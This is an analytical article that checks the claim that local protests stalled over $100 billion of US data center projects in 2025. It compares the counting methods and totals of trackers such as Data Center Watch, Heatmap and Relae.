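Doña Ana County in New Mexico gave up property tax on Project Jupiter. The developers will instead pay $12 million a year, about $55 for each of the county's roughly 220,000 residents. The revenue from the ordinary tax is hard to estimate because the $165 billion in bonds is an upper limit and the equipment will lose value. But if the taxable property were worth a tenth of that limit, a 1 per cent tax would raise $165 million a year.

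The county would have received neither sum if the developers had gone elsewhere. On these invented figures, and counting tax revenue alone, the exemption was worth granting only if the chance that they would have come without it was below 7 per cent. The chance may often be higher. Brookings found that the location of the largest data centers depends on power, land and fiber, and that incentives amount to only about 2 per cent of construction investment in the counties that host them.

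Even if the exemption was necessary, some of the terms could have been better. The 30 payments of $12 million are fixed, so they lose value as prices rise. With inflation of 2.5 per cent a year, the last payment would buy what about $5.7 million buys today. Payments that rose with inflation, or with the value of the equipment on the site, would have avoided this.

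## Where the $100 billion figure comes from and what it measures

Hao told Democracy Now! that protests had "successfully stalled over $100 billion worth" of data centers in 2025. Her most likely source was Data Center Watch, a tracker of local opposition that belongs to the security firm 10a Labs. Four days before the interview, Fortune (2026) reported that the tracker had counted at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025, and described them as "blocked or stalled". The tracker had also counted $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025 alone, which S&P Global rounded to $100 billion, but Hao's "over $100 billion" fits the annual total better.

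Data Center Watch's year-end summary, *Data center opposition has consolidated*, gives two totals for 2025. Its list of findings puts the "potential investment" at $152 billion, while a later paragraph gives "at least $156 billion" in projects with publicly disclosed values. The summary doesn't explain the difference, which is under 3 per cent and doesn't affect Hao's claim.

### Who counts the projects, and for whom

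10a Labs has 28 employees and specialises in AI security, according to Built In's *10a Labs*. It does research and intelligence work for large technology companies and "AI unicorns", meaning private AI companies worth at least $1 billion. On its website, Data Center Watch says it monitors activist groups, officials and social media to help clients "identify and evaluate political risks to large data center projects". It publishes its headline totals for free but charges for the details, and it priced its report on the second quarter of 2025 at $2,500.

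Campaigners quote the $100 billion figure as proof of their strength, but it comes from a firm that sells warnings about them. Such a firm has good reason to look hard for disrupted projects and less reason to leave out doubtful ones. That doesn't make the figure wrong, and a client about to spend a billion dollars on a site would soon lose patience with reports of opposition that didn't exist. Other firms have entered the same market. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Kroll, a large corporate investigation company, now sells data center operators "risk intelligence" on activism and labor tensions, among other things.

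Data Center Watch's first study, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, explains the method. The researchers chose the 28 states where the big American cloud companies were planning or developing data centers of more than 50 megawatts, and searched local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements for opposition. A project counts as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. It counts as delayed if a lawsuit, a longer review, a temporary refusal or strong opposition disrupts its timetable while the developer keeps seeking approval. The total includes the full announced value of both blocked and delayed projects.

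The first study identified 142 opposition groups in 24 states, and by the second quarter of 2026 the tracker had 843 groups in 49 states, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Much of that growth must be real, but researchers who look in more places also find more groups and more stalled projects.

### A few giant proposals make up most of the money

Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition* and *Q1 2026* continue the series, and TechSpot provides the figures for the latest quarter. The last column is each total divided by the number of projects.

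| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The rows can't all be added together because they cover overlapping periods. The 2025 total includes the second quarter, and the first study covers the early months of that year.

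The first study is the most useful for checking because it lists every project. Six blocked projects account for $18 billion and ten delayed ones for $46 billion. Thirteen of the 16 have a disclosed value, with an average of about $5 billion and a median of $1.3 billion. Three proposals account for 79 per cent of the total: the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a $14 billion project in Arizona by the developer Tract, and a $12 billion project in Culpeper County, Virginia. If the lawsuits over the Digital Gateway had ended a few months earlier and construction had gone ahead on time, the total would have been 38 per cent lower, even with the same number of protests everywhere else.

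Similarly, the second quarter of 2025 accounted for 63 per cent of that year's dollar total but only 42 per cent of its projects, unless the tracker later revised its numbers. The year's other 28 projects averaged about $2.1 billion each.

Data Center Watch says the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched the whole of 2025. The projects' total value was 83 per cent of the 2025 figure, but there were 56 per cent more of them than in all of 2025. The number of projects is a better guide to how many places are resisting, since one very large proposal can't distort it.

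### Delays, and money that nobody had spent

Delayed projects made up almost three-quarters of the money in the first study, and officials had already approved some of them. Planners in Powhatan County, Virginia, deferred a $3 billion proposal in July 2024, and the county approved it 3–2 in October. Santa Clara, California, approved a data center after a delay of about five months. The study counts both at full value. Its $79 million figure for Santa Clara is what the company paid for the property.

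"Delayed" can also understate what opponents achieved. The Culpeper project had been inactive for months when the study came out. The study also lists Amazon's data center in Warrenton, Virginia, as delayed and gives no dollar value for it. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), a white paper for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct, reports that a new town council reversed the project's approval and a court ruled its permit illegal.

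Delays still cost developers money. If a year's delay cost a tenth of a project's value, the $46 billion in delayed projects would lose $4.6 billion. Adding the $18 billion in blocked projects gives about $23 billion, roughly a third of the $64 billion headline figure.

Many announced data centers will open late or never, whether or not anyone protests, but a total based on announcements assumes that every project opponents stopped would otherwise have been built. Developers have announced about 190 gigawatts of capacity since 2024, according to the energy research firm Currence (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). About 16 gigawatts were due to open in 2026, but by July only about 5 of those were under construction.

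Missing cost figures, by contrast, lower the trackers' totals. Only about 60 per cent of projects have a published cost, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), and published costs are especially rare early on, when a proposal is most likely to fail. The totals therefore leave out some of the opponents' victories.

### Projects that come back somewhere else

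Tract's Arizona project makes up more than three-quarters of the $18 billion that the first study counts as blocked. Tract withdrew it in the spring of 2024, then announced a similar project in the same area that August, this time with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a nearby replacement as a separate project, so it still counts the original's full value as blocked.

The developer DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, in November 2024 and three months later proposed a building a third of the size on the same site. Without Tract and DC Blox, only $3.3 billion of the $18 billion is left.

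The tracker's rule makes sense for studying local politics, because the residents did get rid of the proposal they objected to. But it is a bad way to work out how much computing the opposition prevented, because a company that loses a site can still use its money and chip orders in another county.

How a project ends affects its chances of returning. Google withdrew a proposal in Indianapolis minutes before the council's vote, which let it apply again after three months instead of the year required after a rejection. Officials in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, blocked this tactic by refusing to let a developer withdraw its project and then voting it down.

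Projects that move may end up in places less able to resist them. Gutierrez studied 46 projects that opponents had stopped or stalled. Only two were in areas ranked in the top fifth nationally for low income, and only four were in areas ranked in the top fifth for their share of people of color. If the sites had been typical of the country, there would have been about nine in each group. But because the study covers only places where opposition had some success, it can't show whether poorer communities lost their fights or developers had proposed few projects there.

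### Protest, power or finance?

Data Center Watch warned in its first study that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape". It was less careful in its year-end summary, writing in one sentence that projects stalled "amid" opposition, moratoria and litigation, and in another that local opposition blocked or delayed them. Hao's wording follows the second, stronger claim.

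Accounts differ on what stopped even Tract's project, the largest in the blocked column. Data Center Watch credits residents who pressed the authorities not to approve the rezoning. In Gutierrez's account, professional planners in two neighbouring cities sent formal letters of objection and there was almost no public testimony, though a local campaign was growing. Both accounts describe opposition, but most people would not consider the planners' letters a form of protest.

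In other cases the causes are hard to separate. Fortune (2026) describes a developer who dropped a 250-megawatt project and blamed changes to the zoning rules. Residents had been protesting, petitioning and attending meetings before that, but they deserve credit for the cancellation only if they caused the rule changes. Data Center Watch reports that the loss of tax breaks contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota. That cause is financial, but the tax breaks ended because legislators had turned against them.

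Data centers that face no opposition also run late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) covers a report by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to half the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays. Axios mentions power constraints and shortages of grid equipment as well as community opposition. By Currence's count, more than a quarter of expected capacity missed its completion date in 2025, and developers quietly postponed another tenth. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data center construction, accepts that delays and cancellations happen but objects to exaggerated accounts of them because it has found other sites on schedule.

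To measure the effect of opposition, researchers would have to compare contested projects with similar uncontested ones. Suppose 60 per cent of contested capacity ran late, against 35 per cent of similar uncontested capacity. Opposition would then explain 25 of the 60 percentage points, or less than half of the delayed contested capacity. None of the trackers adjusts its published totals in this way.

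### Counts of cancellations only

Heatmap Pro, the research service of the climate news site Heatmap, has a stricter count. It found at least 25 projects that developers or officials cancelled in 2025 because of local opposition, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*. That is about half the 48 projects that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed.

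Cancellations have increased sharply since 2025. By the end of September 2026, Heatmap had counted at least $260 billion in cancelled projects for the year. About half of that came in the third quarter, which alone exceeded the total for all of 2025. Heatmap's 2025 total must therefore be below about $130 billion, so it is unclear whether cancellations alone reached Hao's $100 billion.

Relae, the company formerly called Carbon Direct, has a lower figure for the same quarter. It counted 16 projects that community opposition stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, and estimated their value at $64 billion. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally refused seven of them and ruled out four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Heatmap's total for those three months is twice as high. (The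 match with Data Center Watch's original $64 billion is a coincidence.)

*Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as "$271 million", but the correct figure is almost certainly $271 billion. The third quarter alone came to more than 200 times the printed amount. Relae's earlier tally, in Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked*, was over $170 billion from January 2024 to 15 May 2026. Adding the third quarter brings the total to at least $234 billion, which still leaves out six weeks of May and June.

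Relae's total is also less strict than the word "cancellations" suggests. The white paper behind the earlier tally gives a range of $137 billion to $172 billion, so "more than $170 billion" comes from the top of that range. Fourteen of the 46 projects had only stalled. The paper's outcome categories add up to 47, so one project was probably counted twice. The dataset also includes Project Blue, which Tucson rejected but the surrounding county then allowed to continue.

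Gutierrez has better rules than Data Center Watch for deciding whether opposition caused a project's setback. A project qualifies only if opposition directly led to it being refused, reversed or stalled, and problems such as a missing grid connection don't count. But Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a key source and also cites Heatmap, so when the trackers agree, it is partly because they share data.

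Two other estimates are much lower. The consultancy STL Partners estimates that public opposition has disrupted roughly $77 billion of American investment, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). John Egan of Industrial Info Resources, a firm that tracks construction projects, reported 112 cancelled or delayed data centers, worth about $58 billion, that were due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. That is more than twice as many projects as Data Center Watch found for 2025, but their total value is little more than a third as much. The firms evidently value the projects they count very differently.

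### How much did the opposition prevent?

These totals don't directly measure how much construction opponents prevented in 2025, but a rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the problems above. Each row keeps only a share of the previous row's amount.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Announced value of stalled projects | $156 billion | $156 billion |
| Cancelled, not just delayed | 28% leaves $44 billion | 66% leaves $103 billion |
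| Would otherwise have been built | 50% leaves $22 billion | 80% leaves $82 billion |
| Not replaced by a project elsewhere | 50% leaves $11 billion | 80% leaves $66 billion |
| Stopped by opposition, not something else | 60% leaves $7 billion | 90% leaves $59 billion |

The 28 per cent is the blocked share of the money in Data Center Watch's first study. The 66 per cent compares Heatmap's $130 billion in cancellations for the first half of 2026 with Data Center Watch's $198 billion in blocked and delayed projects for the same months. The other percentages are invented. The calculation gives delays no value and ignores projects with undisclosed costs, and both omissions understate the opponents' effect. Someone who fully accepts the $156 billion could still reasonably believe that the opposition prevented less than a tenth of it, or more than a third.

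### Compared with everything being built

When Egan counted 112 stalled projects, Industrial Info Resources was also tracking 1,697 active ones worth slightly over $1 trillion. The stalled projects were worth about 6 per cent as much as the active ones. Data Center Watch's figure of $156 billion would be about 15 per cent of the active projects' value, but the two sources value projects differently.

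The cancelled projects are more often compared with annual spending, which is more misleading because the $260 billion is the full cost of projects that would have taken years to build. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Facebook were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers worldwide around the end of 2025, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). Heatmap expects the largest American technology companies to invest more than $800 billion in data centers and AI in 2026. The cancelled projects equal about a third of that, but if they had taken five years to build on average, the cancellations would have removed $52 billion a year, or about 6.5 per cent of the 2026 spending.

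Electricity demand reflects what AI companies need more closely than money does. The 25 cancelled projects that Heatmap found for 2025 would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts, about 2.5 per cent of the 190 gigawatts that Currence says developers have announced since 2024. In Gutierrez's dataset, the 15 projects that disclosed their capacity total 8.2 gigawatts. If the other 31 were the same size on average, all 46 would total about 25 gigawatts, or 13 per cent of the announced capacity. That would be a serious loss to the industry, but it is an upper estimate, because Gutierrez includes stalled projects and companies may be more likely to disclose the capacity of their largest ones.

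Innis (2026), in *Data Center Construction Drops Amid Record-Low Vacancies*, reported in February that project delays of all kinds had caused construction in major North American markets to fall for the first time since 2020. But by August, Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reported record construction in the first half of the year, using figures from the property company CBRE. Only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main markets was vacant. With so little space free, a delay leaves paying customers waiting, but it also gives a developer who has lost one site a strong reason to find another.

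The companies take the opposition seriously. Microsoft listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" among its operational risks in an October 2025 securities filing, according to the Associated Press story. Vincent names local approvals as a constraint on new data centers, alongside power and fiber. *Megaprojects in the face of moratoriums* (Bousquin, 2026) reported that the biggest companies were still pursuing multibillion-dollar projects in October 2026 despite new state restrictions.

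### What Hao's sentence gets right

Hao's figure of "over $100 billion" is a cautious version of the best-known count, $156 billion. "Stalled" was also a better word than "stopped" or "cancelled", because some of the projects later went ahead. Her larger point, that the opposition had become big enough to matter to the industry, was right in May 2026 and is better supported now.

She left out that the money is the announced cost of unfinished projects, many of which had not been started. She also credited only the protests, although lawsuits, planners, lost tax breaks and power shortages played a part. "Successfully" suggests that the protesters got what they wanted. That is true of the residents whose project went away, but much less true of anyone hoping to slow the AI industry as a whole. A listener could easily have concluded that the protests left AI companies with $100 billion less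 computing equipment than they would otherwise have had, which none of the trackers' data supports.

It would be more accurate to say that in 2025 local opponents helped to block or delay at least 48 data centers with an announced value of about $156 billion, and around 25 projects were cancelled.
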